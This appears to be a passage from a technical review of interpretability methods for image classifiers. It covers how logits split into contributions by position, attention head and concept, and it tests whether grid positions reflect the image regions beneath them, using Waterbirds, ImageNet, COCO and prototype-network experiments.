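Javed and colleagues also argue that the scores are proportional to Shapley values, a measure from game theory that averages a player's effect over all possible teams. This requires a tile's score to stay the same when other tiles are missing. Softmax attention breaks this condition if the model recomputes the weights. In the running example, removing the top left position and sharing its weight equally among the others raises "water" from 0.4 to 1.33 points, so the "waterbird" logit falls by 4.7 points instead of the 5.6 that the beak contributed.

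The additive model splits the logit by position but not by concept, because ψ is still nonlinear within each tile. *Label-free Concept Based Multiple Instance Learning for Gigapixel Histopathology* (2025) criticises the additive model's maps for giving users limited insight, since they highlight regions without describing them. In *Prototype-Based Multiple Instance Learning for Gigapixel Whole Slide Image Classification*, Sun, van Midden and colleagues (2025) train a slide classifier on concepts from a sparse autoencoder, and it performs comparably to leading models. If the classifier is linear in the concepts, multiplying each concept's activation in a tile by its class coefficient and the tile's attention weight gives an exact term for that tile and concept.

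### Splitting CLIP's output over patches and heads

Transformers compute several sets of attention weights in parallel, one for each attention head, and they do so in every layer. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, turned this structure into a sum. CLIP classifies an image by comparing its vector with the vectors of captions such as "An image of a Chihuahua", so a caption's vector plays the part of the class weights. The derivation for CLIP's vision transformers has four steps:

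1. Each layer adds its output to a running vector for every token. The final class token is therefore its starting value plus the outputs of all the attention layers and of all the MLPs, small networks that process each token separately.
2. The output of an attention layer at the class token is a sum over heads and tokens. Each term is the head's attention weight for a token, times a matrix that belongs to the head, times the token's vector.
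3. A final matrix maps every term into the space that images and captions share.
4. The dot product of a term with the caption's vector is the term's contribution to the class.

Writing t_c for the caption's vector, P for the final matrix, M for the head's matrix and z(p) for the token as it enters the layer, the contribution of patch p through one head is

a(p) × t_c · (P × M × z(p))

CLIP also normalises the class token before the final matrix. The sum stays exact if we treat each image's scaling as a constant, as with normalisation after average pooling.

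With several attention heads, a position no longer has a single weight. Suppose one head adds 2 points to "waterbird" per unit of water and another subtracts 1. At a position where their attention weights are 0.5 and 0.1, a unit of water adds 0.9 points. Where the weights are 0.1 and 0.5, it subtracts 0.3. A concept can therefore support a class at one position and count against it at another, even though every attention weight is positive. This can't happen with a single set of weights and a linear classification head.

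#### Which terms matter

The full sum covers every layer, so Gandelsman and colleagues tested which parts they could ignore. They replaced a component's direct contribution with its average over ImageNet's validation images and measured how much accuracy fell. Replacing the contributions of all the MLPs in a large model, ViT-L, lowered accuracy only from 75.3% to 74.1%. Replacing those of all the attention layers except the last four also had little effect, so the researchers analysed the 64 heads in those four layers.

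These are direct effects only. Earlier layers still compute the tokens and influence the attention weights that the last four layers use, so an early layer with a small direct contribution may still be necessary.

#### Labelling the heads with text

An algorithm called TextSpan describes what each head contributes. It starts with 3,498 descriptions, most of them from ChatGPT, and records one head's output for many images. It picks the description whose direction accounts for the most variance in the outputs, removes that direction from the outputs and from the remaining descriptions, and repeats. This produces a ranked list of descriptions for the head.

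One head's top descriptions are about colours, another's about shapes, and another's about the number of objects, but other heads have no clear theme. Keeping only 60 described directions per head, and replacing everything outside these heads with averages, still gave 72.8% accuracy on ImageNet. The described directions therefore preserve most of the information needed to classify images, but this doesn't show that each description correctly names its direction.

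Each term for one head at one patch has both a location in the image and a text description. In one head that specialises in geographical locations, the patches showing the Eiffel Tower contributed most to the description "Photo taken in Paris, France".

The researchers used the labels to reduce the models' reliance on backgrounds in Waterbirds. They hand-picked the heads whose descriptions concerned locations and replaced those heads' contributions with averages. The usual measure on this dataset is worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of bird and background. In ViT-L, it rose from 47.7% to 72.9%. Replacing the contributions of ten random heads instead gave 57.7% in the best of five attempts. The labels were therefore useful for ViT-L, but they helped less in the larger ViT-H, where worst-group accuracy rose only from 37.2% to 43.3%.

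Adding up the terms over heads and layers gives one contribution map per class. The researchers subtracted the average map over all classes to remove whatever every class shares, then compared the resulting maps with object outlines in 4,276 ImageNet photographs. The contribution maps located objects better than a map of raw attention weights did, with an average overlap (intersection over union) of 54.5% compared with 43.8%.

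*Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* (2025) adapts the method to versions of CLIP that end in an attention-pooling layer, and also splits each head's output by channel. A model has far fewer heads than concepts, so a single head usually mixes several concepts, and pairing heads with channels gives finer units. *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* (2024) notes that the original formula doesn't carry over directly to transformers that restrict attention to windows or grids.

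### Attention over segments

Eisenberg and colleagues built a model, SEG-MIL-CBM, that gives every combination of region and named concept its own term. For Waterbirds, it works as follows:

1. CLIP compares the photograph with a list of concepts and keeps the 32 best matches.
2. GroundingDINO, a detector that accepts text, draws boxes around each of these concepts, and SAM, a segmentation network, turns each box into an outline. The pipeline discards segments that are tiny or cover more than half the image, and merges segments that overlap heavily.
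3. An image network processes each segment on its own, with the rest of the photograph masked out, and produces a feature vector h_i.
4. A linear layer, the concept head, converts h_i into concept activations z_i. During training, a penalty keeps z_i pointing in roughly the same direction as CLIP's concept scores for that segment.
5. A small attention network, similar to Ilse and colleagues', reads h_i and computes a weight α_ic for each segment and class. The weights for a class sum to one over the segments.
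6. A linear classifier scores each segment, and the weighted scores add up to the logit.

The formula is

logit_c = Σ over i of α_ic × η_i × (w_c · z_i + b_c)

where b_c is the classifier's bias. The optional area factor η_i gives small segments more influence. It is the segment's share of the image raised to the power −γ, divided by the average of that quantity over all segments. A minimum area stops tiny segments from dominating. With γ = 0.25, the value in the Waterbirds ablation, two segments that cover 1% and 16% of the image get factors of 1.33 and 0.67.

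Concept k in segment i then contributes

**E_ikc = α_ic × η_i × w_ck × z_ik**

This is the general form, with segments as positions and a weight made of three factors, of which only w_ck is the same for every image.

The area factor also affects the bias. The bias terms would otherwise add up to b_c, because the attention weights sum to one, but with the area factor they add up to b_c times the sum of α_ic × η_i. If the 1% segment has an attention weight of 0.9 and the other 0.1, that sum is 1.27, so a bias of 0.5 adds 0.63 to the logit. Eisenberg and colleagues leave this amount out of their maps, but it now varies between images. The concept head also has biases, which remain in the activations, so part of a region–concept term may not come from the image.

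A more serious worry concerns the attention weights, which depend on h_i and not on the named concepts. Information that no concept describes could therefore decide which segments count. The researchers tested this by computing attention from the concept activations instead. They compared this version and several others on Waterbirds, with three training runs each:

| Version | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
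|---|---|---|
| attention over segments | 85.4% | 71.3% |
| attention computed from concepts | 85.4% | 72.2% |
| no training to match CLIP's concept scores | 85.3% | 72.0% |
| average over segments | 82.1% | 66.5% |
| whole image as a single segment | 85.1% | 68.7% |

Attention based on concepts worked just as well, so there is little reason to compute the weights from anything else. Averaging over segments did worse than using no segments, so dividing the image didn't help by itself, and the benefit came from weighting the segments. Attention beat averaging by 4.8 points in the worst group, which is well outside the variation between runs. It beat a single segment by only 2.6 points, and this result is less certain because both versions had standard deviations of more than 1 point.

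Dropping the penalty that ties the concepts to CLIP's scores made no clear difference either, so accuracy on Waterbirds can't show whether the concepts match their names. To test this, the researchers ranked concepts in bird photographs and compared the rankings with human labels of attributes such as wing colour. Mean average precision was 18.4% for contributions, 17.9% for activations and 11.2% for random rankings. The names therefore carry some information about the birds, but multiplying the activations by the weights improved the ranking only slightly.

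### Attention and averaging on frozen encoders

In a frozen encoder, the features stay fixed, and only the pooling and the classifier learn. Comparing pooling rules this way avoids the complication that each rule would otherwise train different features. *Attention, Please! Revisiting Attentive Probing Through the Lens of Efficiency* (2025) reports these ImageNet accuracies for MAE, a vision transformer trained to reconstruct hidden parts of images:

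| Pooling | Extra linear layer before pooling | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| average | no | 66.7% |
| average | yes | 68.0% |
| one set of attention weights | no | 71.7% |
| 12 sets | no | 72.1% |
| 12 sets | yes | 75.1% |
| 64 sets | yes | 75.6% |

Pooling with one set of weights scores 5 points higher than average pooling. Using twelve sets adds little without the extra linear layer, because each set then pools only its own twelfth of the feature vector. With average pooling, the extra layer adds 1.3 points. It can't make that model more expressive, so the gain must come from how training proceeds, which suggests caution about small differences between pooling rules.

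Attention improves accuracy more for some encoders than for others. For DiT, a model trained to generate images, accuracy rose from 32.7% with averaging to 57.0% with 32 sets of attention weights. For SigLIP, which learned from images and captions, it rose only from 84.1% to 86.1%. In the study, attention helped most when an encoder's training shaped its patch tokens instead of a summary of the whole image.

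A further experiment replaced one set of attention weights at a time with equal weights, which removes exactly that set's covariance term. Accuracy fell most when the replaced set had concentrated its weight on a few patches inside the box around the object. This is a correlation across sets, but it is consistent with the identity, in which uneven weights help only if they fall on informative positions. *Beyond [cls]* (2024) found supporting evidence by trying untrained weightings of MAE's patch tokens. Of these, only weights borrowed from DINO, a different encoder, reliably gave better features than MAE's class token.

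Attention improves performance less when the features already contain the information needed for classification. *CAPRMIL* (2025) lets the tiles of a pathology slide exchange information before pooling. With this exchange, averaging, attention and gated attention performed within one standard deviation of one another, though attention gained 0.8% to 2.4% on two harder datasets with several classes.

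Some large reported gains combine attention with a nonlinear classifier. *Video Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures for Facial Expression Recognition* (2026) cites a 17% improvement over linear pooling for V-JEPA, a family of video encoders, and passes the pooled vector to an MLP. It repeats the explanation that nothing in the encoder's training makes the classes linearly separable. If that is right, some of the improvement may come from the nonlinear layers rather than the position weights. With those layers, the logits are also no longer an exact sum of contributions from positions. *Attention, Please!* found little benefit from such additions on image encoders. On MAE's features, its attention pooling with a linear classifier was more accurate than a full transformer block and needed less than a tenth of the computation, so keeping the exact sum did not reduce accuracy there.

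## Which image regions have these sums shown to drive decisions?

Applying a classifier's trained head at every position shows which class leads in each part of the image. Karjauv did this for five pretrained ImageNet classifiers. Three are convolutional (EfficientNet-B0, ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-B), Swin-B is a transformer, and MaxViT-B combines convolution with attention. Each has a 7 × 7 grid, so every photograph produces 49 local predictions.

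ImageNet provides boxes around the labelled objects in its validation photographs. Karjauv counted a cell as foreground if any part of it overlapped a box, and as background otherwise. Karjauv then ran every photograph through each network three times: unchanged, with everything outside the boxes hidden, and with everything inside them hidden. The altered versions are important because local scores show where a class leads, but finding out what that lead depends on requires changing the image.

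### The object's own region

| Network | Image accuracy | Photographs with the correct class in at least one foreground cell | Foreground cells with the correct class | Same share, background hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet | 78.4% | 93.7% | 44.0% | 42.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 80.3% | 94.3% | 33.7% | 33.5% |
| ConvNeXt | 83.7% | 94.7% | 58.3% | 57.0% |
| Swin | 83.1% | 94.2% | 75.2% | 76.0% |
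| MaxViT | 84.7% | 94.8% | 77.3% | 77.1% |

In each of the five networks, over 90% of photographs have at least one foreground cell where the correct class scores highest. This is well above image accuracy, but the test is much looser because one correct cell is enough, while image accuracy allows only one guess per image. With five guesses per image, accuracy is between 94.3% and 96.9%, slightly higher than the one-cell figure in every network.

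The share of foreground cells where the correct class scores highest is a stricter measure. For ResNet-50 it is only a third, although the model classifies four in five photographs correctly. The boxes explain part of this gap, because a box around an animal also includes some of the ground and sky. The rest may come from the averaging, which uses the size of each score and not just which class scores highest. A cell where "ox" comes second to "barn" can still add a lot to the "ox" logit. A class can even have the highest logit for the image without scoring highest in any cell, if it is a close second in every cell and the top class varies from cell to cell.

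Hiding the background changed this share by less than two percentage points in every network, so the local predictions on the object depend very little on its surroundings. This is the study's clearest evidence that the object itself produces them.

Objects without an ImageNet label also show up on the grid. Human annotators have relabelled the validation photographs with every class that applies. The classes that score highest at one or more grid positions include between 89.7% and 92.0% of these labels, while the image's single prediction matches one of them in 84.7% to 88.5% of photographs. Karjauv takes the difference as a sign that pooling suppresses valid labels, but the two figures aren't really comparable. The first is the share of all labels found using up to 49 classes per image, while the second uses one class per image and requires only one match. Wrong classes on the grid also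 don't lower the first figure.

### Photographs that the networks get wrong

ImageNet-A contains unaltered photographs that standard classifiers tend to misclassify. It has no bounding boxes, so Karjauv checked whether the correct class scored highest at any position on the grid.

| Network | Image accuracy | Image accuracy with five guesses | Correct class leads somewhere on the grid |
|---|---|---|---|
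| EfficientNet | 3.8% | 16.6% | 30.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 7.2% | 24.8% | 38.9% |
| ConvNeXt | 17.9% | 43.9% | 51.9% |
| Swin | 18.0% | 42.9% | 51.1% |
| MaxViT | 23.3% | 49.2% | 56.9% |

Karjauv concludes that many of these errors arise in the averaging, where many positions with weaker evidence can outweigh a small object. The numbers are consistent with this, but requiring only one correct cell among 49 is again a loose test. Allowing five guesses from the averaged logits also closes much of the gap. For ConvNeXt, it raises accuracy from 17.9% to 43.9%, 8 points below the grid's figure. The average therefore still ranked the correct class just behind a few others in many of these photographs. It would help to know how often a plausible class that is absent from the photograph also leads in some cell, because if this is common, many of the grid's hits could be luck.

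In an adversarial attack, Karjauv altered the pixels of one photograph over 20 small steps to make a standard classifier predict "sombrero". The predictions at particular locations switched to "sombrero", rather than all positions shifting together, and the attack succeeded once those predictions outweighed the correct evidence elsewhere in the average.

### Background cells

The next table gives the share of photographs in which the correct class leads in at least one background cell.

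| Network | Object visible | Object hidden |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet | 55.3% | 24.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 34.5% | 28.7% |
| ConvNeXt | 55.2% | 34.7% |
| Swin | 89.2% | 35.8% |
| MaxViT | 90.3% | 37.9% |

In Swin and MaxViT, the correct class ranks first in at least one background position in about nine photographs out of ten. Hiding the object lowers that share by more than 50 percentage points, so most of that evidence depended on the object, even though it appeared at background positions. Self-attention can carry information from the object to the rest of the grid, so a map that labels the grass "warthog" is weak evidence that the network used the grass.

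The three convolutional networks start lower and fall by less. Once the object is hidden, all five networks are between 25% and 38%. In those photographs, something outside the box is enough to make the correct class lead in at least one cell, although the network may still mislabel the whole image.

For a few classes, the background alone is almost always enough for the model to pick the right class. With the object hidden, "basketball" still ranked first among the classes in 98% of the basketball photographs for MaxViT and 96% for Swin. The figures were the same for "bearskin", a tall fur hat. Karjauv looked at the images and found that the "basketball" cells often coincided with players and the court, while the "bearskin" cells seemed to respond to military uniforms.

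Some background predictions might be noise, since these classifiers have no class for an empty region. Karjauv tried discarding cells with low scores on several measures, such as confidence and similarity to typical foreground cells. In ConvNeXt, one threshold reduced the background figure from 55.2% to 45.4%, but also the share of correct foreground cells from 58.3% to 54.1%. In Swin, another threshold lowered the foreground figure by 4.5 points and the background figure by only 3.5. Low scores therefore can't explain most of the background predictions.

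### The garden spider

In ResNet-50, hiding the object sometimes added evidence for its class instead of removing it. The background figure rose from 33.3% to 71.8% for "jacamar", a tropical bird, and from 33.3% to 66.7% for "garden spider". One explanation is that the habitat is itself evidence for the animal, and that this evidence becomes visible once the animal is hidden.

Karjauv tested this idea on one photograph of a garden spider in its web:

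1. In the original, cells on the web predict "spider web" and cells on the animal predict "garden spider".
2. With a solid patch over the spider, some of the web cells switch to "garden spider".
3. With the spider removed by an image generator, which fills the gap with more web, the web cells predict "spider web".
4. With the same patch added to this spider-free picture, some web cells switch to "garden spider" again.

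Changing the colour of the patch made no difference. The switch therefore depended on the patch, not on the web alone. Cells next to the patch partly overlap its edge, but nobody knows why this should favour the class of the object that the patch covers. The prediction for the whole image was "garden spider" with or without the patch over the spider, so the change appeared only in the local predictions.

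We can't tell from one photograph how common this is. But some of the 25% to 38% in the previous table may come from the hiding itself, so those figures may overstate how much the networks use context. Repeating the experiment with generated backgrounds instead of solid patches would give a better estimate.

### Images with several objects

The ImageNet networks learned their features and heads together from class labels. To test whether local evidence depends on this kind of training, Karjauv froze ten encoders that had learned from captions or from images alone and trained only a linear head on each. The images came from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with outlines for 80 kinds of object. About 60% of the images contained more than one kind, but each training image had only one label, chosen at random from the objects present.

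The correct class ranked first in at least one cell on the object in 50.7% to 93.5% of images, depending on the encoder. Image accuracy was only 40.2% to 47.8%, partly because predicting another object in the image counted as wrong. The best result came from DINOv2, which was trained without labels, so features can carry local evidence without classification training.

The background results are harder to interpret. With the object hidden, its class still led somewhere in the background of 53.1% to 84.2% of images, far more than on ImageNet. Greater reliance on context is one possible reason, but there are others:

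- COCO has 80 classes instead of 1,000, and six of the ten encoders have grids of 196 or 256 cells instead of 49, so accidental hits are much more likely.
- Hiding an object along its outline leaves its silhouette visible, whereas the rectangles on ImageNet don't.
- Hidden objects may leave related ones in view, such as a plate next to a missing fork.

The heads also rescale each feature vector to unit length, so the local scores on COCO don't average exactly to the logit.

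Karjauv got a cleaner answer from a synthetic experiment with 500,000 training images. Each image contained three to five geometric symbols from a set of 20 and was labelled with one of its symbols, chosen at random. A network can only guess which symbol supplied the label, so the best possible accuracy is the average of 1/3, 1/4 and 1/5, or 26.1%. Both a ResNet-18 and a small vision transformer came close to this.

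The ResNet-18 correctly predicted a symbol in 94% of the cells containing one, compared with 63% for the transformer, whose accuracy fell to 35.5% with further training. The ResNet-18 result shows that a network can learn where objects are even if most objects in any given image are unlabeled and no label gives a location. Karjauv used a light training recipe for the transformer and doesn't treat the difference as a ranking of the two architectures.

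### How much does a Waterbirds classifier rely on the background?

The Waterbirds dataset shows the same types of bird on land and on water. Eisenberg and colleagues used it to test SEG-MIL-CBM, their model that classifies an image from separate segments. For each of 1,000 random test images, they combined all the segments the model had kept into one foreground picture and filled the rest with the image's average colour. They made a second picture from only what lay outside those segments. The model then classified each picture as a single segment, without further training.

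The table follows the dataset's usual order for the four combinations of bird and background:

| Input | Average | Landbirds on land | Landbirds on water | Waterbirds on land | Waterbirds on water |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| all segments, as usual | 84.7% | 97.6% | 70.5% | 77.0% | 98.2% |
| foreground only | 84.1% | 88.7% | 78.1% | 84.1% | 89.3% |
| background only | 61.3% | 90.6% | 30.3% | 34.5% | 97.3% |

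Worst-group accuracy is 70.5% with all segments, 78.1% with only the foreground and 30.3% with only the background. Given only the background, the model is right over 90% of the time when bird and background match and wrong about two thirds of the time when they don't, so it has clearly learned to associate water with waterbirds.

The same comparison measures how much the classifier relies on backgrounds in ordinary use. With all segments, accuracy on landbirds is 27 points higher on land than on water, and accuracy on waterbirds is 21 points higher on water than on land. These gaps shrink to 11 and 5 points with the foreground picture and grow to more than 60 with the background picture.

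The first two rows contain the same parts of the photograph, because SEG-MIL-CBM normally sees only its segments and the foreground picture consists of those same segments. The smaller gaps therefore don't show that removing the background made the model more robust. The model usually weighs each segment separately, but in the foreground picture it sees them all at once. If one segment is a stretch of water, attention can normally give it a large weight of its own, whereas in the combined picture the water and the bird share a single feature vector. This may be why the gaps shrink, but the experiment doesn't test it.

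**Segmentation errors** also limit the result. If the segmentation misses a bird, the bird stays in the background picture, which could account for some of the correct answers there. If a segment includes water around the bird, the foreground picture still contains background. Even a perfect outline leaves a bird-shaped hole in the background picture. Eisenberg and colleagues acknowledge that such failures carry over to their model, and they describe the test as a diagnostic because the foreground comes from the model's own segments.

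The model's ability to locate the bird also seems to come mostly from the segmentation. On a dataset with marked bird parts, the model's localisation score was 56.0%, against 4.4% for random pixels. Ranking the segments by CLIP's scores, without the trained classifier, gave 55.9%.

#### Does dividing the image help?

Eisenberg and colleagues also generated a dataset of dog images called Pawrious. In the training images, 90% of the companion dogs stand on snow and 90% of the working dogs stand in a jungle. Worst-group accuracy was 87.4% for SEG-MIL-CBM and 75.6% for an ordinary network. Two concept bottleneck models that score each concept once for the whole image reached 46.7% and 19.3%, so naming concepts didn't by itself stop a model from relying on the background.

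On Waterbirds, SEG-MIL-CBM reached 72.0% accuracy in the worst group, compared with 60.0% for an ordinary network, but its average accuracy was lower, at 85.7% against 97.3%. DFR, which retrains only the final layer, did much better than SEG-MIL-CBM on both measures, with 92.9% in the worst group and 94.2% on average. In a network with uniform pooling and a linear head, this retraining changes the class weights but none of the feature vectors. If the tested network had that design, the features already held enough information about the birds, and the original weights gave too much importance to the background.

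### A basketball photograph classified as volleyball

Local class scores can show that the players and the court support "basketball", but not which of their features do so. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues examined such features in a basketball photograph that FaCT, their model with dynamic weights, misclassified as volleyball. A pixel map for each class didn't make the reason for the error clear.

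They used a DenseNet-121 with a sparse autoencoder at its last block, and split both logits into contributions from the same dictionary of concepts. They then picked six concepts from the 12 largest contributors to each logit. To name them automatically, they used CLIP-Dissect, which looks for the word whose CLIP scores across many images best match the concept's activations. The table gives the best of its top three suggestions for each concept:

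| Concept | The researchers' description | Automatic label | Contributes to |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | ball | "balls" | both logits |
| B | jersey | "jerseys" | both logits |
| C | person with a shirt | "rugby" | both logits |
| D | limbs | "flexible" | both logits |
| E | – | "volleyball" | "volleyball" only |
| F | – | "basketball" | "basketball" only |

Four of the six concepts are common to both sports. The images that activate the jersey concept most strongly include both sports, so the concept isn't specific to either one. This overlap explains why both classes got high logits and fits the earlier finding that "basketball" often leads at positions showing players.

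It doesn't fully explain why "volleyball" got the higher logit. A shared concept that adds the same amount to both logits doesn't affect which is higher, however large its contribution. The prediction depends on E, F and any differences in how much the shared concepts add to each class. Concept E is an obvious candidate, but attributing the prediction to an active volleyball concept leaves open why that concept was active. A better explanation would trace E to the pixels or to concepts in earlier layers. "Only" may also be too strong, because a concept outside a class's 12 largest contributors could still add a little to its logit.

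A shared dictionary makes this comparison possible. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues also applied *CRAFT* to a ResNet-50 for the same photograph. CRAFT finds a separate set of concepts for each class. The sets for the two sports both included what looks like the same floor, but CRAFT doesn't link concepts across classes, so a reader can't tell whether the network uses one feature for both sports or two.

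### Medical images

Diseases often share signs, so a useful explanation has to compare several diagnoses. *DDxBasis* (2026) adds a concept bottleneck to a frozen image encoder for this purpose. At each layer, learned units compete for the patches and divide the image into a few regions. A unit's contribution to a diagnosis is the strength of its presence multiplied by its weight for that diagnosis. The diagnosis's logit is the sum of these contributions across all layers, plus the biases.

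Training discourages units from contributing to only one class, so that one sign can count towards several diagnoses, as the jersey concept does for two sports. Because no weight can be negative, a sign that makes a disease less likely can appear only as support for other diagnoses, and a reader has to compare diagnoses to notice it.

*DDxBasis* assumes that class evidence can come from the background and from imaging artefacts as well as from a lesion. Karjauv found such artefacts in a collection of COVID-19 chest X-rays. When the feature vectors from individual positions were grouped by similarity, arrows drawn on the X-rays formed their own cluster. This shows that the encoder represents the arrows clearly, but no diagnostic classifier was involved, so it isn't evidence that the arrows influence a diagnosis. The kidney tumour slide that Javed and colleagues examined is stronger evidence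 that misleading regions affect a diagnosis, because its contribution map came from a diagnostic classifier.

### Changing the concepts in a region

Concept directions also let researchers edit a region and see how the prediction changes. Doumanoglou and colleagues do this with their pairs of reading and writing directions. They move a position's feature vector along the concept's writing direction until the reading reaches a chosen level, such as its average in images with or without the concept.

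The sky and haze example shows why the edit needs the writing direction. The vector (8, 5) had a local score of 11 for a class with the weights (2, −1). Subtracting its 3 units of sky along the writing direction, (1, 0), leaves (5, 5). This removes the sky, keeps the haze at 5, and lowers the score to 5, a drop of exactly the 6 points that sky contributed. Moving along the reading direction, (1, −1), until the sky reading is zero gives (6.5, 6.5). This also removes the sky, but it raises the haze to 6.5, and the score is 6.5.

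Doumanoglou and colleagues edited a photograph that a ResNet-18 correctly classified as "driveway" with 69% probability. Replacing the road with the encoding of a building changed the prediction to an apartment building, at 22%. Keeping the road and replacing the building with an airplane changed the prediction to "runway", at 57%. The road fits both a driveway and a runway, and in this photograph the concept next to it determined which one the network predicted.

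Only average pooling and a linear head follow these edits, so moving the airplane elsewhere in the grid wouldn't change the result, as long as it replaced the same features. A real photograph with an airplane in place of the house would pass through all the earlier layers, which might produce different features at the road's positions too.

The same kind of edit can correct a model's mistakes. Doumanoglou and colleagues used their direction pairs to identify and correct faulty behaviour, but only in a toy setting. Benou and Riklin Raviv's traffic light example uses a real photograph, but someone had to find the error and choose the region and concepts by hand. Neither case shows how well such corrections generalise to new images.

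## Does a grid position stand for the image region beneath it?

People usually draw contribution maps over the photograph, so the score at the top left of the grid colours the top left of the image. The contributions add up exactly to the logit, but that doesn't show that each one comes from the image region beneath it. They add up because the steps after the grid are linear, and they would still do so if each feature vector came from pixels on the other side of the image.

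In the waterbird example, the top left position has a "beak" activation of 4 and contributes 2 points. Suppose the activation would be only 3 without the water, because earlier layers respond more strongly to beaks near water. Each unit of "beak" adds 0.5 to the logit, so 0.5 of the 2 points depend on pixels at the bottom of the photograph:

| Position | From pixels at the top left | From pixels at the bottom | Contribution |
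|---|---|---|---|
| top left | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| both bottom positions | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| total | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 |

A map over positions shows the values in the right-hand column, where the beak contributes twice as much to the logit as the water. If we divide the logit by image region instead, the two contribute equally. Hiding the water would lower the logit by 1.5 points, although the map attributes only 1 point to it.

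Write m(p, r) for the amount that image region r supplies to the contribution of position p. Then

logit_c − bias_c = Σ over p Σ over r of m(p, r)

Summing m(p, r) over r gives a map of positions, and summing it over p gives a map of image regions. The two maps are guaranteed to match only if each position depends on its own region alone. In a real network the earlier layers are nonlinear, so the amounts m(p, r) aren't unique unless we choose a rule for dividing each position's contribution among regions.

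### How distant pixels reach a position

A position's receptive field is the part of the image that can affect it. The output of a 3 × 3 filter in the first layer depends on 3 × 3 pixels. A second layer of 3 × 3 filters takes 3 × 3 outputs of the first as input, so it depends on 5 × 5 pixels, and a third depends on 7 × 7. The receptive field grows faster when the network makes its grid coarser. Once the network has reduced a 224 × 224 pixel photograph to a 7 × 7 grid, neighbouring positions are 32 pixels apart, so one more layer of 3 × 3 filters widens the receptive field by 64 pixels.

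Kim, Han and Kwak (2026), in *From Local to Global to Mechanistic*, note that the theoretical receptive field often covers the whole image or extends past its edges. Most of the actual influence comes from a much smaller area, and earlier measurements found that this influence has a roughly bell-shaped distribution. A convolutional position therefore often responds mainly to the pixels near it, but the size of the area that influences it varies from image to image.

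In self-attention, any token can take information from any other in a single layer, so information doesn't have to spread gradually. Karjauv treats positions as independent only as a working assumption. In the occlusion results for the two networks with self-attention, hiding the object removed most of the evidence for its class at background positions, so the evidence at those positions depended on the object.

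Enlarging a 7 × 7 map also turns each cell into a square of 32 × 32 pixels, and smooth interpolation between the cells makes the map look more precise than the grid is. In *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, Brendel and Bethge (2019) objected that it's unclear how a class activation map relates to the pixels, because the feature vectors draw on the whole image.

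### Changing pixels outside the highlighted box

ProtoPNet, a well-known prototype network, marks where a photograph matches one of its learned typical patches. It enlarges its similarity map to the size of the photograph and draws a box around the top 10% of values. Users tend to assume that the match depends on what is inside the box.

Sacha, Jura and colleagues tested this on bird photographs in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations* (2023). For each photograph, they took the most active prototype and changed only the pixels outside its box, in 40 small steps, each chosen to lower the prototype's activation. If the activation depended only on the pixels in the box, it would stay the same.

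| Network | Shift of the box | Activation lost | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 24.0% | 23.7% | 76.4% | 68.2% |
| TesNet | 16.0% | 3.4% | 81.6% | 75.8% |
| ProtoPool | 31.8% | 11.2% | 80.8% | 76.0% |
| ProtoTree | 27.7% | 6.5% | 82.5% | 70.4% |

The shift is 100% minus the overlap between the old and new boxes. These changes are adversarial, so they show that pixels outside the box can affect the match, but not how much they do in an ordinary photograph. Even so, the assumption that a grid position stands for the image region beneath it fails in all four networks.

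The receptive field explains only part of the result. When the researchers replaced ProtoPNet's ResNet-34 with VGG16, which has a narrower receptive field, the loss of activation fell from 23.7% to 7.0%. But all four networks in the table use a ResNet-34, and their losses range from 3.4% to 23.7%. The receptive field limits which parts of the image a position can depend on, while the rest of the design and the training determine how much it depends on them. Sacha and colleagues attribute TesNet's low figure mainly to how it measures similarity.

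They also tried two remedies. The first adds a second pass during training in which the network receives only the highlighted area, and penalises any difference between the two similarity maps. This lengthens training by about 40%. The second hides random rectangles in the training images, which adds almost no training time. With both, ProtoPNet lost only 1.7% of its activation under attack, and its accuracy before the attack stayed the same. Random rectangles alone reduced the loss to 5.0% on photographs of birds but had almost no effect on cars, where the loss was 28.3% with them and 28.4% without. Using both remedies reduced the loss on cars to 1.3%. ProtoPool improved much less, and its best version on birds still lost 8.4%.

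### Does hiding a part change the concept named after it?

A reader expects a concept bottleneck model's "tail colour" score to come from the tail, even if the model has no spatial map. Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024) tested this expectation in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, first on artificial images with a triangle or a square at each of several fixed places. The shapes were independent, so the shape in one place gave no information about the shape in another.

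The networks learned to name every shape correctly, but when the researchers searched for pixel changes outside a shape's own region, they could move its concept score by at least 0.4 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. In networks with seven layers, they could move it by more than 0.9. The seven-layer networks did equally badly when the researchers held the size of the receptive field constant, so depth mattered more than receptive field size.

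That test is very severe because it allows arbitrary pixel values. Blacking out a region is a milder test, and it gives different results. In a seven-layer network, hiding a shape changed that shape's score by 0.50 on average, while hiding another shape changed it by only 0.05. So a network can be vulnerable to adversarial changes elsewhere in the image and still rely mainly on the right region under ordinary masking.

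Even with ordinary masking, hiding an unrelated body part in bird photographs changed a concept's score almost as much (0.107) as hiding the part the concept refers to (0.113). In one example, the network still predicted the colour of a tail that the researchers had blacked out, presumably from the head and body. Labels can encourage this when every bird of a species has the same list of attributes, as in Koh and colleagues' version of the data, because the network can then predict the tail's attributes by recognising the species from any part. The gap between the two changes was wider in everyday scenes from COCO, where the concepts are whole objects (0.095 for unrelated regions against 0.144 for relevant ones).

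Raman and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect this behaviour. Suppose a network already knows some concepts perfectly, and s of their values each predict the tail's colour with an error of at most α. If each of these cues occurs in at least a share β of images, their bound on the error of a predictor that never looks at the tail is

error ≤ α + (1 − β)^s

The second term equals the chance that no cue is present only if the cues occur independently. If ten independent cues each occur in 30% of images, fewer than 3% of images contain none of them. With enough correlated concepts, training for accuracy does little to make the network use the right part of the image.

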